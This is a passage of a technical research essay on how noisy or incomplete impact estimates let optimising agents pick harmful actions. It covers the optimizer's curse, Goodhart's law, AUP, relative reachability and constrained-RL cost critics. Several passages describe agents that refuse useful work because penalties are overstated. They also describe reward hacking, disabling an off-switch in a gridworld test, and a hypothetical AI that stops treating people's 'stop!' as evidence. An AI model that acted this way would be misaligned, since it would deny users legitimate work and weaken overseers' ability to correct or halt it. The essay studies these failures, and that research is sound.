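A robot might be wrong about the cost of damage by a factor of two or three, whether the damage is a scuff mark or a flooded kitchen. The same model then applies to the logarithm of impact:

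ln Î = ln I + ε.

Suppose the noise σ and the spread τ both equal 1 on this scale. A typical estimate is then wrong by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, and the actions differ from each other by similar factors. If the choice among 100 actions depends only on estimated impact, the formula gives an average underestimate of 2.51/√2 = 1.77 in ln I, which corresponds to a factor of e^1.77 ≈ 5.9 in I. If the chosen action appears to do €100 of damage, it would typically do about €590.

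The ratio is about 3.0 for 10 actions, 9.9 for 1,000 and 15 for 10,000. Extra options matter more than they do with additive noise, because each equal step on the logarithmic scale multiplies the ratio by the same factor. Noise again matters more than the number of options. With 100 actions, halving σ to 0.5 reduces the ratio to about 1.8, and doubling it to 2 raises the ratio to nearly 90.

These estimates are unbiased on the logarithmic scale, so each is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by that factor. On the ordinary scale they are too high on average, by a factor of e^(σ²/2), or about 1.65 at σ = 1, because an estimate can be too high by any amount but cannot fall below zero. Dividing every estimate by 1.65 would remove this average bias, but the agent would still choose the same action and would understate its impact 9.7-fold.

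Vilkkumaa and Liesiö apply a model of this kind to 5,610 highway projects for which California's Department of Transportation invited bids between 2000 and 2014, with an average of 5.8 bids per project. A bid is an estimated cost, just as Î is an estimated impact, and the department took the lowest bid in 86% of cases. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion, but the department paid $27.65 billion. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute 67% of the $2.77 billion overrun to selection and 24% to bids that were too low in general, and their model leaves 9% unexplained.

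The share of the overrun due to selection is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 82%. To separate noise from selection, the researchers used the 131 projects with a single bid, where selection was impossible, and assumed that bids on the other projects were equally noisy. They also treated the errors of competing bids as independent, although all the contractors priced the same list of quantities. If the errors were partly shared, selection would explain less of the overrun. The noise they found was modest, at about 13% of a project's cost, but with roughly six options per decision, it was enough for selection to add an estimated $1.85 billion to the overrun.

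### Search without a list of options

Many AI systems never compare a list of actions. In a gradient search, for example, the system starts with one plan and repeatedly makes the small change that most improves its score. A change can improve the score because it lowers the true impact, or because it leads to a plan whose impact the system underestimates. The search makes both kinds of change, since it cannot distinguish them. It therefore selects the final plan from all the plans it could have reached.

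The number of these plans can be enormous even if the system computes few estimates. Suppose the parcel robot's route has twenty legs, with two equally harmful ways to travel each leg, and each of the forty impact estimates has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The robot takes the way with the lower estimate on each leg. With only twenty comparisons, it selects the route with the lowest estimated impact out of more than a million. On average, that route's impact estimate is too low by 0.56 per leg, or 11.3 in total.

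If the errors of all these routes were independent, the underestimate would be nearly 22. It is lower because routes that share legs also share errors. A route of forty legs would double the underestimate to 22.6. The underestimate grows in proportion to the number of decisions in the plan, because a longer plan has more possible versions and more noise in its total. It can therefore be large for long plans even though mₙ grows slowly.

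In a gradient search over continuous plans, such as the exact curve of a path, the number of options is infinite, but neighbouring plans have almost the same error. The effective number of options is roughly the number of plans with separate errors that the search can reach. That number is hard to determine in practice.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to estimate how fast the underestimate grows for language models. It describes best-of-n sampling as subject to the winner's curse, which worsens as n grows. It then compares best-of-n with the standard objective for training a model on human feedback, which is to maximise the reward model's score while staying close to the original model. KL divergence measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. The paper's variant of best-of-n draws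 a random number of answers and comes very near the best possible trade-off between score and divergence. When the average number of answers, n, is large, the variant's divergence is close to ln n − 1.

A model that reached the best trade-off at a divergence of 10 would therefore select about as strongly as a procedure that generates some 60,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. If scores are normally distributed, the expected maximum of that many is about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. The comparison is idealised, because real training does not reach the exact optimum, but it shows that an agent trained by gradient steps can have a large effective n while producing only one answer at a time.

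## Can more search make an action look safer while its true impact rises?

As an agent compares more actions, the estimated impact of its choice can fall while the true impact rises. In the normal model, this happens when more useful actions tend to have more impact and the penalty weight λ lies within a certain range. If estimates sometimes miss most of an action's harm, it can happen even when the agent chooses by estimated impact alone.

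### When useful actions change more

The size formula in the previous section assumes that useful actions are no more harmful than others. The parcel robot's routes violate this assumption, since their task value and true impact have a correlation of 0.91.

Let ρ now stand for this correlation, which is positive, and keep the rest of the normal model. The noise is still independent of everything else. The standard deviation of the score U − λÎ becomes

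s = √(u² − 2λρuτ + λ²(τ² + σ²)).

As before, the winning score is on average mₙ × s above the mean. Any other quantity that is jointly normal with the score moves with it in proportion to their covariance. Statisticians call the accompanying value a concomitant, and *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) credits the rule to David and Galambos. For the chosen action,

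average difference from the mean action = Cov(quantity, score) × mₙ / s.

The table applies this rule to an example with ρ = 0.5, u = 2, τ = σ = 1, λ = 0.75 and 100 actions. Worked figures without a named source were again calculated directly.

| Quantity | Covariance with the score | Difference from the mean action |
|---|---|---|
| Task value U | u² − λρuτ | +4.28 |
| True impact I | ρuτ − λτ² | +0.33 |
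| Estimated impact Î | ρuτ − λ(τ² + σ²) | −0.66 |

The chosen action is estimated to be 0.66 units less harmful than the average action but is actually 0.33 units more harmful. More search widens this gap. With a million actions, the chosen action's estimated impact is 1.28 units below the average and its true impact is 0.64 units above it.

The signs of the covariances give the range of λ in which this happens. Estimated impact falls with more search when

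λ > ρuτ / (τ² + σ²),

and true impact rises with more search when

λ < ρu / τ.

In the example these limits are 0.5 and 1. The upper limit, ρu/τ, is the extra task value that comes on average with one more unit of true impact. If the penalty per unit of impact is below this limit, harmful actions tend to add more task value than the penalty subtracts, and a wider search finds more of them. The lower limit is the extra task value that comes on average with one more unit of *estimated* impact. It is smaller because part of the variation in the estimates is noise unrelated to task value.

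The lower limit equals the upper limit times τ²/(τ² + σ²). Without noise, the limits are equal, and the estimate and the truth always move in the same direction. If σ were 2 in the example, the range would run from 0.2 to 1.

| Penalty weight λ | Task value | Estimated impact | True impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.01 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| 0.25 | +4.94 | +0.66 | +0.99 |
| 0.5 | +4.69 | 0 | +0.67 |
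| 0.75 | +4.28 | −0.66 | +0.33 |
| 1 | +3.76 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +2.67 | −2.14 | −0.53 |

A designer who raises λ until the robot's logged impact stops growing with more search will stop at 0.5. With 100 actions to choose from, the true impact is then still 0.67 above that of the mean action, and the designer would have to double λ to remove the excess. Fitting task value against logged impact also gives 0.5, so the designer cannot find the right value that way either.

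### What still improves

In this model, more search never lowers the chosen action's average true net score, U − λI, because the covariance between the true and computed scores equals the variance of the true score, which cannot be negative. In the example, the chosen action's true net score is 4.03 above the average. That is less than the computed 4.77, but still much better than a random choice.

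Whether the rise in true impact is a failure therefore depends on what λ means. If the designer would really accept one unit of impact for 0.75 units of task value, the agent has made good trades. But if the designer added the penalty to keep impact low and picked λ for convenience, a better planner causes more damage even though the logged impact is lower.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a similar problem in general form. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, where the two can be correlated. If both are normal with mean zero, the average goal among options that score above a high threshold m is about

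m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a and b are the variances of the goal and the discrepancy, and c is their covariance. To apply this to an impact penalty, take −λI as the goal and count everything else in the score, including task value, as discrepancy. Then a + c equals λτ(λτ − ρu), which is negative when λ is below ρu/τ. This is the same upper limit as before.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that, when the variables are normal, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect and the goal still improves. However, they assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which prevents the coefficient from being negative. The formula also holds without that assumption. If the goal is low impact and task value varies more than the penalty, true impact can increase without limit as the threshold rises.

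### When search gains nothing

The net score keeps improving because normal errors are rarely extreme. Thomas and Kwa (2023) studied other kinds of error in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. In their model, each option has a true value V and an error X, and the optimiser sees only V + X. It picks at random among options where V + X is at least a threshold t, and t then rises. For an impact penalty, V would be the true net score and X would be λ(I − Î), the underestimate in units of score.

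The answer depends on the upper tail of X, or how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. If a normal variable is at least 4 standard deviations above its mean, it has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above. Extreme values of either part of the total are so rare that a high total usually includes a contribution from both. A heavy-tailed variable has a tail that falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, if the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, a value that exceeds 4 has a 51% chance of exceeding 5. A very high total then usually comes from an extreme value of one part and an ordinary value of the other.

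*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states the two results as theorems. In both, V and X are independent and V has a finite mean.

- **Heavy-tailed error.** Suppose X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and the tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. Then the average of V among the selected options tends to its average over all options, so in the limit the search gains nothing.
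- **Light-tailed error.** Suppose the probability that X exceeds t + 1, divided by the probability that it exceeds t, tends to zero, as it does for normal errors. If V has no upper bound, its average among the selected options then grows without limit.

The proof of the first result divides the selected options by their true value, using a boundary h that grows slowly with t:

1. Options with V below −h are too rare to affect the average.
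2. For options with V between −h and h, the error must be close to t or larger. The tail of X is so flat there that an option with a somewhat higher V is hardly more likely to pass, so V keeps its original distribution.
3. Options with V between h and t − h need two fairly large parts, which is much less likely than one extreme part.
4. Options with V above t − h need an extreme true value, which is much rarer than an extreme error.

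Nearly all the selected options are therefore in the second group, and their average true value is ordinary.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, harder selection first improves the goal and then returns it to the unselected average. They suggest, as a rough rule for such errors, that selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

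One commenter on the original post objected to the word "catastrophic", since doing no better than without optimisation is only a return to the starting point. The reply was that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that a random outcome could be disastrous if a very capable system produced it. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the post's technical appendix, gives a short proof that independence rules out an average result worse than random. For any fixed error x, an option passes if V is at least t − x, and removing the options with lower V cannot reduce the average.

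Independence is a strong assumption, and light tails offer much less protection without it. Suppose V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Every estimate is unbiased and every error is light-tailed, yet the average V of the selected options tends to zero, because only mediocre options have errors large enough to reach a very high total. If every option had the same noise, V would grow without limit, so making the estimates of the best options more accurate removes the benefit of search.

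### An impact estimate that cannot fall below zero

Impact estimates that cannot be negative, such as AUP's, change the problem in two ways.

First, the agent cannot underestimate an action's impact by more than that impact, because the estimate Î cannot be negative and so I − Î is at most I. Errors therefore depend on true impact, except in trivial cases. For example, an error of −30 is possible for an action with an impact of 40, but for an action with an impact of 10 it would give an impossible estimate of −20. If some actions are harmless and errors are independent of impact, the agent cannot underestimate any action's impact. Heavy-tailed overestimates are still possible, but they make the agent reject actions, which reduces task value without doing damage.

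Second, the score U − λÎ can never exceed U. If only impact counts, the score cannot exceed zero, so the threshold t cannot rise forever and neither theorem applies directly. If task value also counts, a very high score requires a very high task value. The heavy-tailed result could still apply if, by an unusual coincidence, each extra unit of impact came with λ extra units of task value, because net value would then be unrelated to impact.

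With a floor at zero, the outcome of a long search for low impact depends on the average true impact of actions whose estimates are close to zero. If errors are proportional, as in the previous section's logarithmic model, those actions are nearly harmless. With normal errors in ln Î, the light-tailed theorem applies to the logarithms, so the chosen action's true impact keeps falling as the search continues, although the agent understates it by a growing factor.

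A sensor that sometimes fails gives a very different result. Suppose true impacts follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. The sensor fails at random in one estimate out of a hundred, and the estimate is then zero. The designer divides all the other readings by 0.99, which makes every estimate unbiased. The agent takes the action with the lowest estimate and breaks ties at random.

| Number of actions | Average estimated impact of the choice | Average true impact of the choice |
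|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 10.0 |

With ten actions, the sensor usually works for all of them and the agent finds a mild one. With a thousand, some estimates are almost certainly zero because the sensor failed, and the agent picks one of those actions at random. The estimated impact has fallen at every step, but the true impact has returned to its starting level. Thomas and Kwa's conclusion also holds here, although their theorem doesn't apply. The effect doesn't require a heavy tail, a correlation between usefulness and harm, or a harm that the measure always misses, since a second reading of the same action would probably reveal the damage.

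About ten actions is the best number in this example. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion about misspecified objectives rather than noise. They prove that, under certain conditions, highly capable pursuit of a fixed objective leads to catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting capability by the right amount then avoids catastrophe and gives valuable outcomes.

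A long search can also do worse than a random choice if the sensor fails more often for more harmful actions. Suppose half of the actions have an impact of 10 and a failure rate of 1%, and the other half have an impact of 40 and a failure rate of 4%. Rescaling can again make every estimate unbiased. But four in five of the zero estimates belong to the more harmful actions, so the action chosen by a long search has an average true impact of 34, compared with 25 for a random choice. Thomas and Kwa think such a pattern is likely because they expect more complicated or optimised plans to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate.

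El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case. The errors average zero and have the same variance for every option, but their tails are thicker for worse options. As selection increases, the true goal becomes infinitely bad. This result requires unbounded errors, so it does not carry over unchanged to an estimate with a floor. They also informally discuss a case closer to an impact penalty, in which the measure has no long upper tail but the true goal has a long lower one. The largest errors then occur at the worst outcomes, and the danger depends on how bad those outcomes can be. They call this discussion somewhat speculative because their theorems for such tails assume independence.

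### Keeping the agent close to a reference policy

A designer could also limit the search by keeping the agent close to a reference policy, as training on human feedback keeps a language model close to the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that the usual limit on KL divergence does not prevent the problem when the reward is heavy-tailed. A policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence by choosing extreme-reward actions slightly more often.

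Suppose that under the reference policy the probability of a score above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. A score above 1,000 then has a one-in-a-billion chance. If a new policy raises that chance to 1%, the average score rises by about 15, while the new policy's divergence from the reference policy is only 0.15. If scores were normally distributed, the average could rise by at most 0.55 standard deviations at the same divergence. If the extreme scores come from errors, the higher average brings no true benefit.

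The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by another model. A targeted search for high-scoring sequences also found nothing extreme enough to exploit easily. This suggests, but does not prove, that the models' errors are light-tailed too. Yet earlier experiments had found that true performance eventually falls under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the difference arises because error and true value are not independent.

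Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 instead of 0.15. For a broad class of heavy tails, they prove that limiting this divergence limits how far the average reward can rise. Their bound for best-of-n selection grows roughly as (ln n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Going from 10 options to 1,000 triples ln n, which multiplies this term by 1.7 for normal-like tails (θ = 2) and by 9 for heavier tails with θ = 0.5.

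They tested the method on a small language model with an artificially heavy-tailed training reward. Under KL regularisation, the training reward generally kept rising, but the score from a stronger reward model, a stand-in for human judgement, rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi regularisation, the stronger model's score was much more stable and typically rose before levelling off. The theorem limits only the reward that the agent optimises, so it rules out runaway errors but doesn't guarantee any true improvement. A commenter under the original post, discussing a related bound by Cassidy Laidlaw, says such a limit is probably useful only if the reference policy is already capable, since the new policy cannot make any outcome vastly more likely.

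## What kinds of error do real impact measures make?

The normal model assumes that impact estimates are correct on average for each action. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) and similar measures break this assumption in two ways. Their formulas turn errors in either direction into apparent impact, which overstates small impacts. They also leave out some kinds of harm entirely, and better estimates do not reveal them.

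### How AUP overstates small impacts

Each term of the AUP penalty is the absolute difference between two learned values, one for acting and one for doing nothing. Suppose an action has no effect on an auxiliary goal, and the learned difference has a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The error is as likely to be positive as negative, but the absolute value counts both as impact. The term therefore averages s√(2/π), or about 0.80s, when it should be zero.

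If the true change is large, an error rarely reverses its sign, so errors raise the term about as often as they lower it and nearly cancel. The table shows this for true losses of various sizes, with all figures in units of s. The last two columns apply to a measure that counts only losses. Worked figures without a named source come from direct calculation.

| True loss | Average reading, all changes count | Excess | Average reading, only losses count | Excess |
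|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.17 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 0.02 | 2.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

The penalty for doing nothing is always exactly zero, however badly the agent has learned, because it compares the learned value of doing nothing with itself. Overestimated penalties therefore make every harmless action look worse than doing nothing, so the agent may refuse useful work.

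In the gridworlds of *Conservative Agency*, for example, the default λ was 0.67 and the reward for reaching the goal was 1. If s were a tenth of the average auxiliary value, the penalty for each harmless move would be about 0.67 × 0.08 = 0.053. The final move is penalised for ending the episode, so it adds only 0.33 to the score. An agent that needed seven harmless moves before the final one would score higher by standing still. The agents in the experiments did reach their goals, so their errors were presumably smaller.

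Noise also makes small impacts hard to tell apart. Suppose there are 30 auxiliary goals, the default number in those experiments. One action leaves them all unchanged and another changes each by 0.5s, so the true penalties are 0 and 15s. The estimated penalties average 23.9s and 26.9s. If all the errors are independent, the more harmful action gets the lower estimate in about 28% of comparisons. With unbiased errors of the same size, this would happen less than 3% of the time.

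In practice the errors are not independent, because the learned value of doing nothing enters the penalty of every action. This shared error can reverse the ranking of actions, unlike the shared camera error in the earlier example, because the penalty takes an absolute value. Suppose the agent could attain 7 on some goal by doing nothing, but has learned a value of 5. A harmless action that leaves the attainable value at 7 gets a penalty of 2, while a harmful action that reduces it to 5 gets a penalty of zero.

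The overstatement offsets the optimizer's curse only for nearly harmless actions. If an agent with one auxiliary goal chooses the action with the lowest estimate from ten harmless ones, that estimate is still about 0.1s too high. If all ten actions cause a true change of 3s, the lowest estimate is about 1.5s too low, as in the normal model.

### Relative reachability

A related measure counts only losses. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by how much harder an action makes it to reach other states of the world. The reachability of state y from state x is

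R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, the maximum is over its possible policies, and γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.97, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of zero. The impact of being in state s instead of the baseline state s′ is

d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

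Breaking a vase, for example, makes every state where that vase is intact unreachable. Breaking a second vase makes more states unreachable, so the measure rises with the amount of damage. An older measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, places relative reachability and AUP in one class of "value difference" measures. Both apply a function to each change in value and add up the results. AUP uses |x|, and relative reachability uses max(x, 0), which counts only losses. Both functions are convex (they bend upwards), so by Jensen's inequality unbiased noise in the values can only raise the average reading. Because max(x, 0) is half the sum of x and |x|, noise adds exactly half as much to a loss-only term as to an AUP term. In a loss-only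 term, noise also penalises some actions that make states easier to reach and should have no penalty.

However, errors in learned reachability are not symmetrical. Krakovna and colleagues' agents start by assuming that no state can be reached from any other, and revise this when they observe a route. An unfamiliar state therefore looks worse than it is. If the household robot opens a cupboard for the first time and has never closed one, every state with the cupboard closed seems unreachable.

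The opposite error occurs when the agent doesn't know what it could have done from the baseline. If the robot has never found the way into the cellar, it estimates the cellar's reachability as zero both before and after it jams the door, so the measured loss is zero. Further exploration would correct this error, but until then the penalty doesn't discourage the robot from jamming the door.

The exact measure compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider intractable for anything more complex than gridworlds. They suggest using a set of representative states instead. If an agent picks 100 states at random, the estimate is unbiased, ignoring any noise in reachability. But an action that makes 1% of all states unreachable has a 37% chance of affecting none of the sampled ones, in which case the estimated impact is zero. If the agent draws a new sample for each estimate,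 this error is noise and a second estimate will probably reveal the damage, but if it keeps the same sample, every estimate will miss it.

### When more auxiliary goals help

Averaging over more auxiliary goals reduces noise if the errors are independent. With 30 goals and large true changes in the same direction, the standard deviation of the average error falls from s to 0.18s. Harmless actions are still penalised too much, because every term is too high by 0.80s on average.

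Averaging over many goals helps much less if one world model supplies all the values. Suppose the parcel robot's model wrongly predicts that a vase will survive a knock. Every goal that involves the vase then seems unaffected, however many such goals there are. If the errors for any two goals have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average error is still 0.72s with 30 goals, and adding more goals cannot reduce it below 0.71s.

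If an agent chooses among 100 actions by estimated impact alone, and s and the spread of true impact are both 1, the optimizer's curse makes it underestimate the chosen action's impact by an average of 1.77 with one goal. With 30 goals, the average underestimate is 0.08 if the errors are independent and 1.05 if their correlation is 0.5. Errors that all goals share for a single action still affect which action the agent chooses, whereas errors that all actions share often don't.

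The experiments give mixed evidence on how many auxiliary goals AUP should use. In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated goals were enough in a task where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner. They later tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of much larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, and were surprised to find that one goal worked well and more than two worked poorly.

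Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal can suffice because damage tends to change how well the agent could achieve many different goals. They do not explain why four or eight goals did worse. In these tests, all the auxiliary rewards came from the same one-number summary of the screen, so extra goals could add little new information. This might explain why extra goals did not improve the results, but not why the results got worse.

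The SafeLife agents also used imperfect value estimates. The researchers trained a neural network for a million steps to estimate the value of each auxiliary goal, then froze it while the agent trained on the penalised reward for another 3.9 million. The errors in a frozen network do not average out over time, so the agent can keep returning to any action whose impact the network understates.

When the researchers trained agents on more environments, the agents with a one-number summary earned less reward. They speculate that the summary could not represent so many environments, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and the penalty less meaningful. At high values of λ, the agents stopped moving. Both noise and real side effects can cause this, and the experiment does not separate the two.

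### Errors in the target itself

A perfectly computed impact measure can still miss harm. *Goodhart's Curse* distinguishes, for AI systems in general, between what people value, the formal target they give the system, and the system's current estimate of that target. As the system learns, its estimate approaches the formal target, but the target does not get closer to what people value.

An impact penalty uses an estimate, Î, of the true impact, I, as the measure formally defines it. Noise is the gap between Î and I. A blind spot is a kind of harm that the measure systematically misses because I itself leaves it out. For example, a cleaning robot might frighten a child without changing how attainable any auxiliary goal is. The estimate is then correct, and the underestimate, as defined here, is zero.

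AUP depends on the hope that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the correct one, which Turner (2022) states openly in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. Where that hope fails, AUP can miss harm.

Comparing outcomes with inaction makes impact measures miss several kinds of harm. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee in it anyway, so the penalty does not count coffee that the agent spills. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define a sensible default that does not depend on the task.

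Impact measures can also underestimate delayed effects. In one of the gridworlds, the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within its first two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, with a reward of 1 per step, and γ is 0.996. If it disables the switch immediately, the goal is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. If it does nothing for one step, the goal is still worth 249, because the calculation assumes that the agent will pursue this goal from the next step on and disable the switch then. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with shutdown would give 250. This error would occur even if the agent had learned the values perfectly. Turner and colleagues found that the simple version of AUP failed this test, except when λ was above 1.

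Their remedy is to use a model of the environment to predict what happens if the agent continues to do nothing. This catches the shutdown but still misses some delayed harm, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show with the following example:

1. An agent has to open the door of a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase.
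2. When the agent opens the door, the model predicts the broken vase and the agent pays the penalty. It pays the same amount whether or not it closes the door afterwards.
3. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open and the vase would break. The broken vase is now part of the baseline, so closing the door earns the agent nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent did nothing from the beginning. That baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, but in their earlier experiments it also led agents to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

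Effects can be distant in space as well as time. Turner and colleagues note that an agent's auxiliary values may not reflect what it does to faraway parts of the world.

Better estimates can make a blind spot more dangerous. *Goodhart's Curse* imagines an AI system whose target is a definition of human values in terms of human brains. While the system is uncertain about brains, it treats people's warnings as evidence and acts cautiously. After it scans a brain and resolves all its uncertainty, it finds that the definition favours feeding people heroin, and it no longer treats shouts of "stop!" as evidence about its target.

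A designer who adds a safety margin for uncertain impact estimates faces the same risk. The margin may keep the agent away from a blind spot while the estimates there happen to be uncertain, but more data will reduce the margin without removing the blind spot. The missed harm can also be far larger than ordinary noise, which matters because the result of strong optimisation depends on the tail of the error, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved.

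### What happens to features that the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study omissions without noise in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people want more of each of L attributes of the world. Limited resources force trade-offs between them, and each attribute has a lower bound. A robot maximises a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes.

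Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. People care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If no amount can fall below zero, the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

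The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. True utility, the proxy and the resource cost must all be continuous and increase with each attribute they depend on. For every utility level u, the states that the available resources allow and that are worth at least u must also form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that any change becomes impossible or undesirable if it goes far enough. Under these conditions, for any proxy and any u, maximising the proxy eventually pushes true utility to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

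An impact penalty is a natural response to this result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every gain in the proxy is a real gain if the robot holds all omitted attributes constant and the proxy is correct for those constant values. They add that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is difficult. An impact penalty does not hold constant any attribute that its measure misses.

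Neither theorem covers a penalised score exactly, because the score can fall when a measured attribute increases. But the argument for the first theorem needs only one attribute that still raises the score when it increases, such as delivery speed. When resources are limited, the agent scores higher by sacrificing whatever the measure misses.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is too weak a condition, because the theorem predicts a loss only if the lower bounds are low enough. Neth illustrates this with two features, x and y, whose sum is true utility. Neither can fall below zero, and they must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so the set of possible values is compact. A system that maximises only x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If both features started at 3, utility falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if both started at 2, it rises from 4 to about 4.25.

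Compactness is also too strong a condition, since it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. Neth shows that a version of the same example with a worst possible value violates compactness. Maximising x in that version still drives y to zero and misses the best outcome.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", every best possible state has some omitted feature above its minimum, so maximising the proxy cannot lead to a best state. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present, so maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

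The second condition is easier to check for a household robot. If the house's wiring works today, and no improvement in parcel delivery could make up for ruining it, a robot whose objective ignores the wiring will eventually do more harm than good. Neth points out that these results concern only the long run, so a designer cannot use them to work out how much optimisation is safe.

### A small blind spot and a large number of options

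A blind spot in the impact measure still affects the choice of an agent that picks from a list, though such an agent may never push an omitted feature to its minimum. Suppose 90% of actions are harmful and the impact measure detects 99% of them. It gives the other 1% an estimate of zero, as it does every harmless action. The penalty is so large that the agent rejects every action with a non-zero estimate, then takes the one with the highest task value from the rest. Task value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless actions and 1 for harmful ones.

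| Number of actions | Harmless | Harmful but missed | Best harmless task value | Best missed task value | Chance of taking a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 9 | 2.51 | 2.49 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 3.24 | 3.47 | 66% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 900 | 3.85 | 4.21 | 79% |

With 1,000 actions to choose from, the best harmless action and the best harmful action that the measure misses have about the same task value. With 100,000, the harmful one's task value is 0.36 higher, even though the measure is just as accurate and only about 8% of the actions that pass are harmful in both cases. The gap grows because harmful actions are more likely to have extremely high task values, and a wider search finds more extreme values.

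If harmful actions were no more useful than harmless ones, the agent would take a harmful one about 8% of the time, however many options it had. If instead the measure missed only 0.1% of harmful actions, the best missed action would not be as useful as the best harmless one until the agent had roughly 20 million options.

A higher penalty weight would change nothing here, since the agent already rejects every action with a non-zero estimate. If the measure gives 1% of harmful actions an estimate of zero at random, a second, independent estimate would help, because only one harmful action in 10,000 would get zero both times. A second estimate would not help if the measure gives zero to the same actions every time.

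## Has the effect been measured in trained agents?

In constrained reinforcement learning, the closest setting that researchers have measured, trained agents tend to underestimate harm. The agent learns to predict the cost of its actions and has to keep the total below a limit. The designers define the cost and the agent observes it, so these experiments do not directly test an impact penalty. Experiments with AUP show that a penalty based on learned estimates can reduce side effects, but they do not show how wrong the estimates were.

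### Cost critics that predict too little harm

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward and a cost after each action. For example, a simulated robot might pay a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds a speed limit. A cost critic is a learned function that predicts the total future cost of an action, with later costs counting for less. Many algorithms turn the cost limit d into a penalty, so that the agent maximises

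Q̂_r − λ(Q̂_c − d),

where Q̂_r is the predicted reward and Q̂_c is the cost critic's prediction. Since λd is the same for every action, this score ranks actions in the same way as U − λÎ. The main difference is that the algorithm adjusts λ during training, raising it when the predicted cost is above the limit and lowering it when the predicted cost is below.

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared predicted costs with true costs for two algorithms. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour, and PID Lagrangian adjusts λ with a feedback controller. The researchers measured true cost by averaging over 1,000 episodes of the agent's current policy. Both algorithms consistently underestimated cost during training in several environments. The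 paper plots the gap over time but does not give its average size.

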